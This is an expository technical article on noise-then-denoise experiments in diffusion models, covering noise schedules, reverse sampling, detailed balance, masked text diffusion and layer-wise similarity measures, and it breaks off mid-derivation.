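# Noising and Regenerating a Sample to See Which Features Survive in Diffusion Models

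## How diffusion models add and remove noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The same network can rework an existing picture. Someone adds noise to the picture, stops before only noise is left, and has the model remove the noise. The result is a new picture that shares some features with the original. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) demonstrates this with a picture of a snow leopard. After light noising, the model produces a leopard with different eyes. After heavier noising, it produces other animals, including a wolf whose eyes, nose and ears resemble the leopard's and a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

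Researchers use this procedure, the noise-then-denoise experiment, to find out which features of a sample survive and how much noise they can withstand. They also call it a forward-backward, forward-reverse or U-turn experiment. The noise time t is the step at which noising stops, and the regenerated sample is the clean sample the model produces at the end.

### Adding noise

An image enters the model as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scale them to lie between −1 and 1. Call the clean list x_0. The forward process then takes T steps, and each step shrinks the list slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

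x_t = √(1−β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t η_t

Here η_t is a fresh list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The small numbers β_1, …, β_T are the noise schedule, which the designer usually fixes in advance. If the data had variance 1, the shrinking keeps the overall variance at 1.

Nobody has to run the steps one by one. Write α_t for 1−β_t. After two steps the original carries the factor √(α_1α_2), and the two doses of noise, being independent and Gaussian, merge into a single Gaussian whose variance is α_2(1−α_1) + (1−α_2) = 1 − α_1α_2. The same happens at every further step, so with ᾱ_t for the product α_1α_2⋯α_t one jump is enough:

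x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) η

ᾱ_t is the signal fraction, the share of the noised sample's variance that comes from the original when the data have unit variance. It falls from 1 to nearly 0 at a rate that depends on the schedule. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 steps, with β_t rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. This gives a signal fraction of about 0.90 at step 100, 0.52 at step 250, 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1000. The same noise time may correspond to quite different amounts of noise under different schedules, so the signal fraction is safer to compare. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) points out that one can define the schedule through the noise variance 1−ᾱ_t instead of β_t.

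### Removing noise

Undoing one noising step exactly would require the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t. That depends on the distribution of all images, which nobody can write down, so a network has to learn an approximation. Ho and colleagues take a training image, pick a step t at random, make x_t in one jump with a known η, and have the network predict η from x_t and t. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. A trained network gives the reverse step

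x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, z is new Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its size. The formula treats the step back as Gaussian, which is accurate only when β_t is small. That is one reason for taking so many steps.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the noise added during denoising balances the network's prediction. The prediction pulls the sample towards likely images, and the new noise lets it move among them. Two runs from the same x_t therefore end in different pictures.

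### What an ideal reverse process would return

Suppose the network were perfect, so that every reverse step drew x_{t−1} from its true distribution given x_t. The forward process has no memory, since x_t depends on x_{t−1} and on nothing earlier. The same holds in the other direction: to anyone who knows x_{t−1}, x_t gives no further information about x_{t−2}. The probability of a whole path back from x_t is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

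p(x_0, …, x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(x_{t−2} | x_{t−1}) ⋯ p(x_0 | x_1)

Running the reverse steps from a noisy sample x_t produces a path whose endpoint is a draw from p(x_0 | x_t), the distribution of clean samples given the noisy one. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for this in continuous time, infinitely many steps and no error in what the network has learned.

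Bayes' rule shows what this distribution looks like:

p(x_0 | x_t) ∝ p(x_0) · exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t)))

The first factor, p(x_0), is how common the clean image is, and the second is how well it fits the noisy one. At low noise, the second factor excludes everything except near copies of the original. It excludes very little at high noise, so the first factor mostly determines which images are likely. The ImageNet model that Sclocchi and colleagues used receives no class label, so p(x_0) covers leopards, wolves, butterflies and everything else in the dataset.

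If the original came from the data distribution, then, given x_t, the original and the regenerated sample are two independent draws from the same p(x_0 | x_t). For example, if the clean image behind x_t is a leopard with probability 0.6 and a wolf with probability 0.4, the two pictures belong to the same class with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A feature survives to the extent that the clean images compatible with x_t agree on it. With a perfect model, this depends only on the data and the noise, not on the network's internal workings.

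Real models fall short of this because their networks make errors and they take a finite number of steps. Some samplers are also designed for a different purpose. Lai and colleagues describe a deterministic one, the probability flow ODE, which gives the right distribution of images at each noise level if it starts from many different noisy inputs. From one fixed x_t it always produces the same image, so it cannot sample p(x_0 | x_t), even with a perfect network.

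### The score and the average clean sample

Many values of η could have produced a given x_t, so a network that minimises squared error learns to predict their mean. This mean is closely related to the score, the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noised samples at step t. The score points in the direction in which the probability of a noisy sample increases fastest.

For a single known x_0 the gradient is easy to work out from the Gaussian formula: it is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x_0)/(1−ᾱ_t). The score of p_t is the average of that expression over p(x_0 | x_t). Solving for the average of x_0 gives

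E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1−ᾱ_t) ∇log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is Tweedie's formula. It converts between the score, the average noise and the average clean sample, so a network needs to learn only one of them. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a companion formula for computing the spread of p(x_0 | x_t) from how the average clean sample changes with x_t.

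The average of the clean samples that could have produced a given noisy sample is usually not a possible sample itself. Suppose the data consist only of the numbers +1 and −1, and a noisy value came from +1 with probability 0.7. The average is 0.4, which never occurs in the data, whereas an ideal reverse process returns +1 in 70% of runs and −1 in the rest. With images, the average is blurry where the compatible pictures disagree, while a full reverse run gradually fills in those areas to produce one sharp picture. Estimating x_0 from x_t in a single step gives the average, so it isn't equivalent to a noise-then-denoise experiment, though it takes much less compute.

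### Masking as noise for text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be perturbed with a small amount of Gaussian noise, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) observes, and the common substitute is masking. The forward process replaces tokens with a special mask symbol, and the model learns to fill them in. In *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), each token is masked independently with probability t, where t now runs from 0 to 1. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data* instead uses T steps and masks each surviving token at step t with probability 1/(T−t+1). Multiplying the survival probabilities through step t gives (T−t)/T, so the fraction of tokens masked is on average t/T. This fraction corresponds to the noise level for images.

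To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked sequence, predicts all the hidden tokens, keeps a few of the predictions, hides the rest again and repeats. Its training resembles that of BERT, an older language model that also learned by filling in blanks. The main difference is that masked diffusion varies the share of hidden tokens at random, which makes it possible to generate whole texts. In a noise-then-denoise experiment on text, researchers mask part of a passage and have the model refill it.

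Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel a little, whereas masking wipes out some tokens and leaves the others untouched. In standard masked diffusion, according to *IDLM* (2026), a visible token stays as it is for the rest of the run. Every unmasked token therefore survives, and the experiment only tests the masked positions. An ideal model would draw all the masked tokens jointly from p(x_0 | x_t). Actual samplers fill several blanks at once and choose each token separately, which, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) notes, neglects the correlations between them. If a gap could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", such a sampler may write "New Angeles" and cannot correct it later. This matters for any experiment that measures which tokens change together, though filling fewer tokens per step, over more steps, reduces the problem.

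Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that most language models still write one token at a time, but reports a revival of methods that use continuous noise for text. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) describes masking as the prominent approach among large diffusion language models. *LLaDA MoE v2* is one attempt to scale up masking, and Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, presents a model with 25.2 billion parameters that uses discrete diffusion to refine blocks of 256 tokens in parallel.

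### Layers and activations

Researchers can judge by eye whether a wolf has a leopard's ears in a handful of pictures. For thousands, they measure such features with a second network, typically an image classifier trained to identify the object in a photograph. This probe network plays no part in the noising or denoising.

A classifier consists of layers, the first of which computes a list of numbers from the pixels. The second computes another list from the first list, and so on up to the last layer, which gives one score per class. Each layer's numbers are called its activations. In a convolutional network, the type that Sclocchi and colleagues used, each number in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image. Later layers combine neighbouring patches, so their numbers depend on larger and larger regions.

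The classifier's early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, and its late layers respond to the class of the object. Sclocchi and colleagues take this from earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus that visualised the insides of convolutional networks, and they use the layers as a proxy for levels of structure in the image. The proxy is reasonable but indirect, because no layer detects only a single feature such as ears, and the activations reflect what one classifier learned for its own task.

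### Fine to coarse, and part to class

The literature on these experiments uses two scales that are easy to confuse. The first is spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of brightness and colour, ranging from broad, low-frequency patterns to fine, high-frequency ones. Blurring a photograph removes the high frequencies. The second scale is level of abstraction. Sclocchi and colleagues break a snow leopard down into a head and paws, the head into ears, eyes and mouth, and these into edges. Low-level features are local properties near the bottom of this hierarchy, such as edges, textures, colour patches and small parts. High-level features, such as the class, belong to the sample as a whole.

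Low frequency and high abstraction often go together, because whole objects, such as an animal, tend to be larger than their parts, such as its eye. But a broad patch of blue is low in both frequency and abstraction, and two species of bird may differ only in a thin stripe above the eye, so a high-frequency detail can determine the class.

Ho and colleagues used both scales to describe a single set of regenerated faces. They write that at large t "only large scale features are preserved", but refer to "high-level attributes" in the caption. Sclocchi and colleagues agree that light noise changes only details, but reject the claim about heavy noise because in their pictures the class changes while small parts may survive. Some of this disagreement is probably about words. A butterfly that keeps the leopard's colours is clearly a counterexample if "large scale" means high-level, but not if it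 means low spatial frequency. The faces could not have settled the matter because the collection contained no other class for a picture to turn into.

Some researchers describe images through wavelet coefficients, which record how much detail an image has at each location and scale. Sclocchi and colleagues mention a finding that the dependencies among these coefficients do not form a tree, whereas their own account of wholes and parts assumes that dependencies do. They suggest that the choice of variables may explain the difference.

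## Running the noise-then-denoise experiment

The experiment needs a trained diffusion model, some original samples and a measure of similarity. For images it has six steps:

1. Choose originals x_0, preferably ones that the model did not see in training.
2. Choose several noise times t between 0 and T.
3. For each original and each t, draw noise η and compute the noisy sample x_t in one jump.
4. Run the reverse steps from x_t down to a clean sample, drawing new noise at each step.
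5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise.
6. Compare each regenerated sample with its original and average the results separately for each t.

For text, step 3 masks tokens and step 4 fills them in. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (Kang, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of masked tokens as the noise level.

At t = 0 there is no noise to remove, so the output is the original. At t = T almost none of the original signal remains, so the output is a new sample unrelated to the original. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) describes the same limits for groups. If all the originals are cats, the regenerated samples are all cats when t is close to 0 and have the dataset's usual mix of animals when t is close to T. Unrelated photographs can still resemble each other a little, so the baseline for any similarity measure is its value for unrelated pairs,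 which may not be zero.

### Why regenerated samples follow the data distribution

Suppose the model is exact, and write U_t(x → x′) for the probability that the original x yields the regenerated sample x′. Kang and colleagues prove that

p(x) U_t(x → x′) = p(x′) U_t(x′ → x)

This property is called detailed balance. If the originals come from the data distribution, a given leopard turns into a given wolf exactly as often as that wolf turns into that leopard. The proof takes three lines, where q(x_t | x) is the probability of getting x_t by adding noise to x:

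U_t(x → x′) = ∫ q(x_t | x) p(x′ | x_t) dx_t

p(x′ | x_t) = q(x_t | x′) p(x′) / p_t(x_t)

p(x) U_t(x → x′) = ∫ p(x) p(x′) q(x_t | x) q(x_t | x′) / p_t(x_t) dx_t

The first line describes the experiment, the second is Bayes' rule, and the third combines them. Swapping x and x′ does not change the third line, so the two sides of the claim are equal.

Summing both sides of the claim over all originals x turns the left side into the distribution of regenerated samples. The right side becomes p(x′), because the probabilities of everything that x′ could turn into sum to 1. Regenerated samples therefore follow the data distribution at every noise time. As t grows, the outputs as a whole should keep the same quality and mix of classes, while each output depends less on its own original.

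### Where the experiment came from

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion models and included an early experiment similar to this one. They took held-out pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, added noise until signal and noise were equally strong, and sampled clean images that could have produced the noisy ones. The sampling method they described adjusts every reverse step to fit the noisy picture, rather than starting the reverse process partway. Both methods target the same distribution, p(x_0 | x_t), but the paper presented the experiment as a demonstration of denoising and used a single noise level.

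Sclocchi and colleagues credit Ho, Jain and Abbeel with the protocol. Ho and colleagues noised real portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection for 500 of 1000 steps and then denoised them, which gave high-quality reconstructions. They also blended pairs of noisy portraits before denoising them. The resulting faces varied smoothly in pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background, but not in eyewear. With more noise, the blends became coarser and more varied, and after 1000 steps they were entirely new faces.

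Meng, He and colleagues (2021) made the procedure into an editing tool, *SDEdit*. A user paints a rough picture in coloured strokes, and the model turns a noised version of it into a realistic photograph. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the painting. Meng and colleagues found that noising to a time between 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, works well for reasonable paintings. A user can search within that range by asking for a more faithful or a more realistic result. An all-white image needs more noise, because even the closest realistic photograph is far from it. Stroke paintings don't come from the data distribution, so the detailed-balance guarantee doesn't apply to them. The process makes them more like photographs, so some of the features they lose are the ones that made them unrealistic.

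The name "U-turn" comes from *U-Turn Diffusion* (Behjoo and Chertkov, 2025; first posted in 2023). Behjoo and Chertkov wanted to generate new images without going all the way to pure noise, so they needed to know how early the process could turn back and still produce something new. One of their tests uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of a classifier's activations on two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. FID alone is misleading here because near copies of the originals score very well, so they also started the reverse process from artificial noise that contained no picture. Where both starts give similar scores, the original no longer matters much. On ImageNet this happened around step 200 of 255.

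Their other test is an autocorrelation, the average of (x_0 · x̂_0)/(x_0 · x_0) over many originals x_0, where x̂_0 is the regenerated sample. A perfect copy gives 1. They proposed switching from noising to denoising once the value falls to 1.2 times its level at full noise, which again gave about step 200. The level at full noise differed considerably between classes. Behjoo and Chertkov attribute this to features that a whole class shares, such as the colour of oranges.

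They call the turning point the memorisation time. The term means only that switching from noising to denoising before this point returns something close to the starting picture, not that the network has stored a training image. On CIFAR-10 they placed it between steps 150 and 250 of 512, depending on the picture, and saw the class change between steps 250 and 400.

The CIFAR-10 images were clear when the noise time t was low or high, but some were blurred or ambiguous in between, where FID was also worse. An exact model could not produce this pattern, because its outputs would follow the data distribution at every t. Network or sampler errors must therefore matter more at intermediate noise, which includes the range where the class begins to change.

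### Random and deterministic samplers

Step 4 of the procedure draws new noise at every reverse step, whereas deterministic samplers such as the probability flow ODE draw none. Behjoo and Chertkov point out that using a deterministic sampler breaks detailed balance, although the overall distribution of images stays correct.

A deterministic sampler can make a feature seem to survive noise better than it does under p(x_0 | x_t). Suppose the data are again +1 and −1, equally common, and a noisy value came from +1 with probability 0.7. With a random sampler, the original and regenerated values agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability flow ODE must send half of all noisy values to each number, and its paths cannot cross, so every positive value, including this one, goes to +1. The regenerated value then agrees with the original with probability 0.70.

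The effects are harder to predict with real pictures. In Behjoo and Chertkov's deterministic runs on CIFAR-10, some pictures changed class several times as t increased, while a car never changed class. Once t was large enough, increasing it further no longer changed the output, whereas random samplers kept producing different pictures. This may be because each series reused the same noise draw η. At high noise x_t is almost entirely η, so the deterministic sampler would follow nearly the same path back each time.

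### Models with and without class labels

Some diffusion models receive the class as an extra input. If the researcher supplies the original's label, the reverse process samples from p(x_0 | x_t, class), and the regenerated sample keeps its class no matter how much noise was added. Behjoo and Chertkov's ImageNet model worked this way. A photograph of a hen could become a different hen but not a palace, so the runs showed when individual pictures stopped being recognisable but not when the class was lost. Their CIFAR-10 model did not use labels, and its regenerated samples did change class.

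Li and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The reverse process has to use the distribution of all the data, even if the originals come from only one group. If it used only that group's distribution, the outputs would follow that distribution at every noise level. In a text-to-image model, a prompt describing the original would cause a similar problem, because it supplies information that the noise was supposed to remove.

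### How many runs, and on which images

A single regenerated sample is weak evidence of how likely the original's class was to survive, because it shows only whether the class survived in that run. If the true probability is p, an estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is 0.16 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred. Behjoo and Chertkov sometimes saw a new class appear at one noise time and the original class return at a later one. Chance can easily produce this, since even at full noise a tenth of runs should land in the original's class if ten classes are equally common.

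Averaging over pictures can hide how abruptly each one changes class. Suppose every picture changes class abruptly, but the steps at which they change are spread evenly between 250 and 400. The average probability of keeping the class would then decline steadily over 150 steps, though no individual picture behaves that way. Behjoo and Chertkov found large differences of this kind even between pictures of the same class. Repeating the experiment many times on each of a few originals, as well as a few times on many, helps separate the randomness of the runs from the differences between pictures.

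The choice of originals also matters, because a model may have memorised some of its training images. In the extreme case, it has learned a distribution that contains only those images. It would then turn a lightly noised training image back into the same image, so all the features would seem to survive, but it would turn a new image into one from the training set. The remedy is to use held-out originals, or to run the experiment on both training and held-out images and compare the results. A higher loss on held-out data than on training data is a rough sign of memorisation. Ho and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 models needed at most 0.03 bits per dimension more to encode test images than training images, and took this as a sign that the models were not overfitting. However, the average gap could be this small even if the models had memorised a few images.

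### Converting step numbers to signal fractions

A result such as "the class changes at step 500" can be interpreted only if the noise schedule is known. If two models both have T = 1000, but one uses the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues and the other uses the cosine schedule from *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, step 500 corresponds to a different noise level in each.

The linear schedule leaves a signal fraction of about 0.08 at step 500. The cosine schedule defines the signal fraction directly:

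ᾱ_t = f(t)/f(0), where f(t) = cos²( (t/T + 0.008)/1.008 · π/2 )

At t = 500 this gives 0.4938/0.9998 ≈ 0.494, so the same step number leaves 8% signal in the linear model and 49% in the cosine model. Step 500 of the cosine model has the same amount of noise as about step 261 of the linear model, and step 500 of the linear model has the same amount as about step 818 of the cosine model. If a class disappeared at step 500 in the linear model and at exactly the same amount of noise in the cosine model, it would seem to last more than 300 steps longer in the cosine model.

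Some models add noise without scaling down the original pixel values, so x_t = x_0 + ση. Dividing by √(1+σ²) brings this into the usual form, with a signal fraction of 1/(1+σ²). Equal amounts of signal and noise, as in Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' demonstration, mean σ = 1 and a signal fraction of 0.5. Behjoo and Chertkov's models are also of this type, and their steps are unevenly spaced, so "step 200 of 255" doesn't mean the process was 78% complete in any useful sense.

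The schedule also affects which noise times are worth testing. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* reports that, for 64 × 64 images, a model with the linear schedule could skip up to a fifth of the reverse process without getting much worse. Runs that start anywhere in the last fifth of noise times therefore repeat almost the same experiment. Choosing noise times at evenly spaced signal fractions avoids wasting runs there.

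Even equal signal fractions aren't fully comparable between image sizes. If a larger version of a photograph uses a 4 × 4 block of pixels for each original pixel, averaging each block cuts the noise variance by a factor of 16 and leaves the broad shapes intact. The subject therefore stays recognizable in the larger image at noise levels that make the smaller one unreadable.

### Two completions from one noisy state

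A variant of the experiment starts from pure noise instead of an existing sample. The model denoises as far as step t, then the researcher copies the partly denoised sample and lets the model complete both copies with independent noise. Ho and colleagues did this with faces, splitting the process at steps 1000, 750, 500 and 250. Faces that split at step 1000 differed a great deal, while those that split later shared attributes such as gender, hair colour, eyewear and pose. They conclude that the sample at step 750 already encodes such attributes, although they aren't visible in it and the signal fraction is only about 0.003. Ho and colleagues were describing these branched faces, not regenerated photographs, when they remarked that large-scale features survive at large t, which Sclocchi and colleagues dispute.

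*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) quantifies the variant with φ(t), the probability that the two copies end in the same class. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to discrete data. A deterministic sampler would complete both copies identically, so *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) switches to a random one for this measurement. With two classes, it places the split where φ crosses 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

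If the model is exact, branching and noise-then-denoise measure the same thing, because both compare two independent draws from p(x_0 | x_t). φ(t) is then also the probability that a regenerated sample keeps its original's class. With an imperfect model the two can differ, because branching compares two generated pictures, while noise-then-denoise compares a generated picture with a real one. A flaw that the model puts into every picture makes two generated pictures look more alike but makes a regenerated sample look less like a real photograph. Branching is convenient for theory and needs no data, but only noise-then-denoise tests what happens to real pictures.

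### Cutting off the end of a text

Ordinary language models write from left to right and have no noise to remove, so Li and colleagues treat deleting the end of a text as adding noise. They then have the model write the ending again. A story about a cat will probably still be about a cat after a small deletion, but the new version may be about a dog if the deletion includes the first mention of the cat.

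Researchers tried this on the responses of three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to reasoning and mathematics questions. For 400 questions from each of seven test collections, they cut the response at various points and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times per cut to estimate the probability of reaching the same final answer. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, this probability changed by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts in 42.2% of responses from Llama 3.1, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen 2.5.

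This version is cleaner than the one for images in one respect, because the originals are the model's own answers and rewriting the end samples from the model's distribution of continuations. If the sampling settings stay the same, the model is exact by definition and detailed balance holds. Branching is also no longer a separate variant, because cutting a text at a given point leaves only one possible beginning, whereas a picture has many possible noisy versions at a given t. Rewriting the end is therefore the same as running the model again from that intermediate state.

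The drawback is that the cuts always remove tokens in the same order. Li and colleagues showed this by having Llama fill in five blanks, choosing between a pirate and a ninja, then a dog and a cat, and so on. The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where a cut removed the word that settled a choice. The choice of pirate survives longer than the choice of dog only because it comes earlier in the text, not because it is more abstract. Li and colleagues also constructed forward processes that hide the positions of a sequence in any chosen order, and the position hidden last survives the longest. Gaussian noise and random masking don't impose a reading order, but they also destroy some features sooner than others for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

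## Measuring similarity layer by layer

After noising and denoising a sample, researchers compare the result with the original by computing a separate number, the layer similarity, for each layer of a probe network. A single number for the whole comparison would not show which features survived. For example, a wolf with a leopard's ears resembles the leopard in one respect and differs from it in others.

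### From two samples to one number per layer

The researcher feeds the original x_0 to the probe, records the activations at every layer, and does the same with the regenerated sample x̂_0. Call each entry in a layer's list a unit, and write a_i(x) for the activation of unit i. Before comparing the two lists, the researcher standardises each unit, using its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i over a reference set of ordinary samples:

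z_i(x) = (a_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

A value of 2 means that the unit's activation is two standard deviations above its average. The similarity at layer ℓ is the cosine of the angle between the two standardised lists:

S_ℓ = Σ_i z_i(x_0) z_i(x̂_0) / (‖z(x_0)‖ ‖z(x̂_0)‖)

The sum is over all units in the layer, and ‖z‖ is the square root of Σ_i z_i². The result is 1 if the units deviate from their averages in the same proportions for both samples, about 0 if the deviations are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

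A convolutional layer applies the same detector at many positions, and each position counts as a separate unit. Kang and colleagues flatten these units into one long list, so the similarity depends on where a feature is as well as whether it is present. Suppose a detector covers four positions and gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for the original and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the regenerated sample. If the average at each position is 0.25, the centred lists have a cosine of −1/3, although both pictures contain the feature. Later layers are usually less sensitive to such shifts, so moving an ear by a few pixels lowers the similarity more in the early layers.

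### Why each unit needs centring

In a layer with two units, the activations might be (10, 11) for the original sample and (11, 10) for the regenerated one. The raw cosine is (110 + 110)/(100 + 121) = 0.995, which suggests that the two are nearly identical, but it is high almost entirely because both units usually have activations of about 10. If each unit's reference mean is 10.5, subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the cosine is −1.

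The mean has to come from many other samples. Subtracting the mean of these two alone would make any two different lists exact opposites. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if K lists are centred on their own mean and then have equal norms, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(K−1), whatever the data. This average is −1 for two lists, about −0.01 for a hundred and practically zero for 50,000.

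Offsets like the 10 in this example are common in real networks. *The False Resonance* (2026) paired speech recordings at random and compared them using an emotion-recognition network. The raw cosines lay between 0.92 and 0.98, so related recordings could score only slightly higher than unrelated ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compared the centres of activation clusters. The average cosine was 0.362 in a language model and 0.298 in DINOv2, an image network, and centring brought both to within 0.002 of zero. The values before centring are the informative ones, because centring pushes the average towards zero whatever a network has learned.

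### Why centring may not be enough

Some units vary far more than others. If one unit has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 1, that unit accounts for 10,000/10,099, or 99%, of the variance. The cosine then depends mostly on whether that unit was on the same side of its average for both samples.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found units of this kind in four language models. Removing one of the 768 units in a late layer of BERT changed the cosines so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. These units were often associated with full stops or the first position in the text. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant units hardly changed either model's predictions.

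They then tested several remedies against human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three units still dominated. Standardising worked best overall. Judged by raw cosines, the last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after correction they matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The apparent difference between layers had come from the measure, and any experiment that ranks layers by their similarity could have the same problem.

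One drawback of standardising is that it gives every unit equal weight, including those that hardly matter. A unit that responds to a rare feature may barely vary across a small reference set, so dividing by its tiny standard deviation inflates its effect whenever that feature appears.

### The recipes in use

Sclocchi and colleagues measure similarity using ConvNeXt Base, a convolutional classifier whose top five predictions include the correct ImageNet label 96.9% of the time. They compute the means and standard deviations from the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each noise time, they compare 10,000 original images, ten from each class, with their regenerated samples and report the most common similarity, which is the peak of the distribution. The layers they compare include the logits, which are the final class scores.

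Kang and colleagues use the same kind of probe for images, with 100 reference images and 20 originals. They average the results over the runs for each image, then over images. They call the rescaling "whitening", although strict whitening would also remove correlations between units. Their main results leave out the class scores, but including them doesn't change the findings qualitatively. With 100 reference images, each unit's estimated mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. The same error enters both samples, so it adds about 0.1² = 0.01 to the similarity of unrelated pairs. This matters only at high noise, where Kang and colleagues had to zoom in on values below 0.1 to tell the layers apart.

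Their recipe for text is different. The originals are 256 passages of 128 tokens, and the probe is Mistral 7B, an ordinary left-to-right language model. At each layer Mistral has one list of activations per token, so Kang and colleagues average over tokens to get a single list ā_ℓ. They then subtract a baseline μ_ℓ, the average activation over texts that the diffusion model regenerated from almost fully masked passages:

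S_ℓ = cos(ā_ℓ(x_0) − μ_ℓ, ā_ℓ(x̂_0) − μ_ℓ)

With this baseline, the product of the two lists averages about zero near full masking, where the regenerated texts have mean μ_ℓ and are unrelated to the originals. Averaging makes the measure far less sensitive to position than the one for images, so the average may hardly change if a phrase moves by three words.

The text recipe doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a few units could dominate the similarity measure. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models, including Mistral 7B, have enormous activations in a few fixed units at certain tokens. In the model that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined, these activations pointed in nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. Subtracting the baseline removes a constant contribution, but this one may vary slightly. If the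 regenerated text has more Mistral tokens than the original, averaging over tokens dilutes the huge activation more. Its location can vary too. *House of Cards* (2024) finds it at Mistral's first delimiter, such as a full stop, unless a start-of-text marker comes first, whereas *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also found it at the starting token. Repeating the analysis with standardised units would show whether any of this affects the results.

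### Peak, median and mean

The shape of a curve can depend on whether it plots the peak (the most common score) or the mean. Suppose that at some noise time 60% of the regenerated samples score 0.9 at a late layer and the other 40% score 0. The peak is 0.9 and the mean is 0.54. If the proportions are reversed, the peak is 0 and the mean is 0.36. Moving a fifth of the samples from one group to the other lowers the peak by 0.9 but the mean by only 0.18.

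If the share of high-scoring samples falls steadily from 100% at step 300 to zero at step 700, the mean declines in a straight line over those 400 steps, while the peak stays at 0.9 until step 500 and then drops to 0. The peak can therefore drop suddenly even when the number of samples that keep their class changes gradually. The mean, in contrast, can hide abrupt changes because it averages over pictures.

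An early layer's similarities may instead form a single hump that slides downwards, in which case the peak moves as smoothly as the mean. Plotting peaks for every layer could then exaggerate the contrast between an abrupt late layer and a smooth early one. But the use of peaks can't fully explain the change in the order of the layers, because Kang and colleagues also see that change in their means.

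The median jumps like the peak does, when half the samples have changed groups. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, use the median in a related experiment, in which two denoising runs influence each other up to a chosen step and then continue separately. They compare the final pictures with a ResNet-50 classifier, take the median cosine similarity over 32 pairs, fit an S-shaped curve and report its midpoint. For the weakest coupling, the midpoint is step 63.6 out of 100, with a 95% interval from 50.0 to 96.6. With so few pairs, a few changes near the halfway mark can move the median a long way, which may explain some of this uncertainty.

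A peak is still worth reporting because outliers don't affect it and many samples have that value, whereas no sample in the 60–40 example scores near 0.54. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which compares the outputs of separately trained models, takes its illustrations from the 20 pairs of pictures closest to the mean similarity. These pairs are typical if the scores form one cluster, but not if they form two. Twenty images are too few to locate a peak, but 10,000 are enough. Histograms at several noise times would settle the question better than any single summary.

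### Comparing one layer with another

A cosine similarity of 0.95 can mean that two representations are unusually different, if the average pair in the same layer scores higher. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of a layer where two random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two uses of the same word that score 0.95 in that layer are less alike than two random words are on average.

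The baseline varies with depth. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average cosine between random words of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. A simple calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose every activation list is a shared offset of length c plus an individual part of length d, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the offset and to each other. The cosine between two unrelated lists is then

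c² / (c² + d²) = 1 / (1 + (d/c)²)

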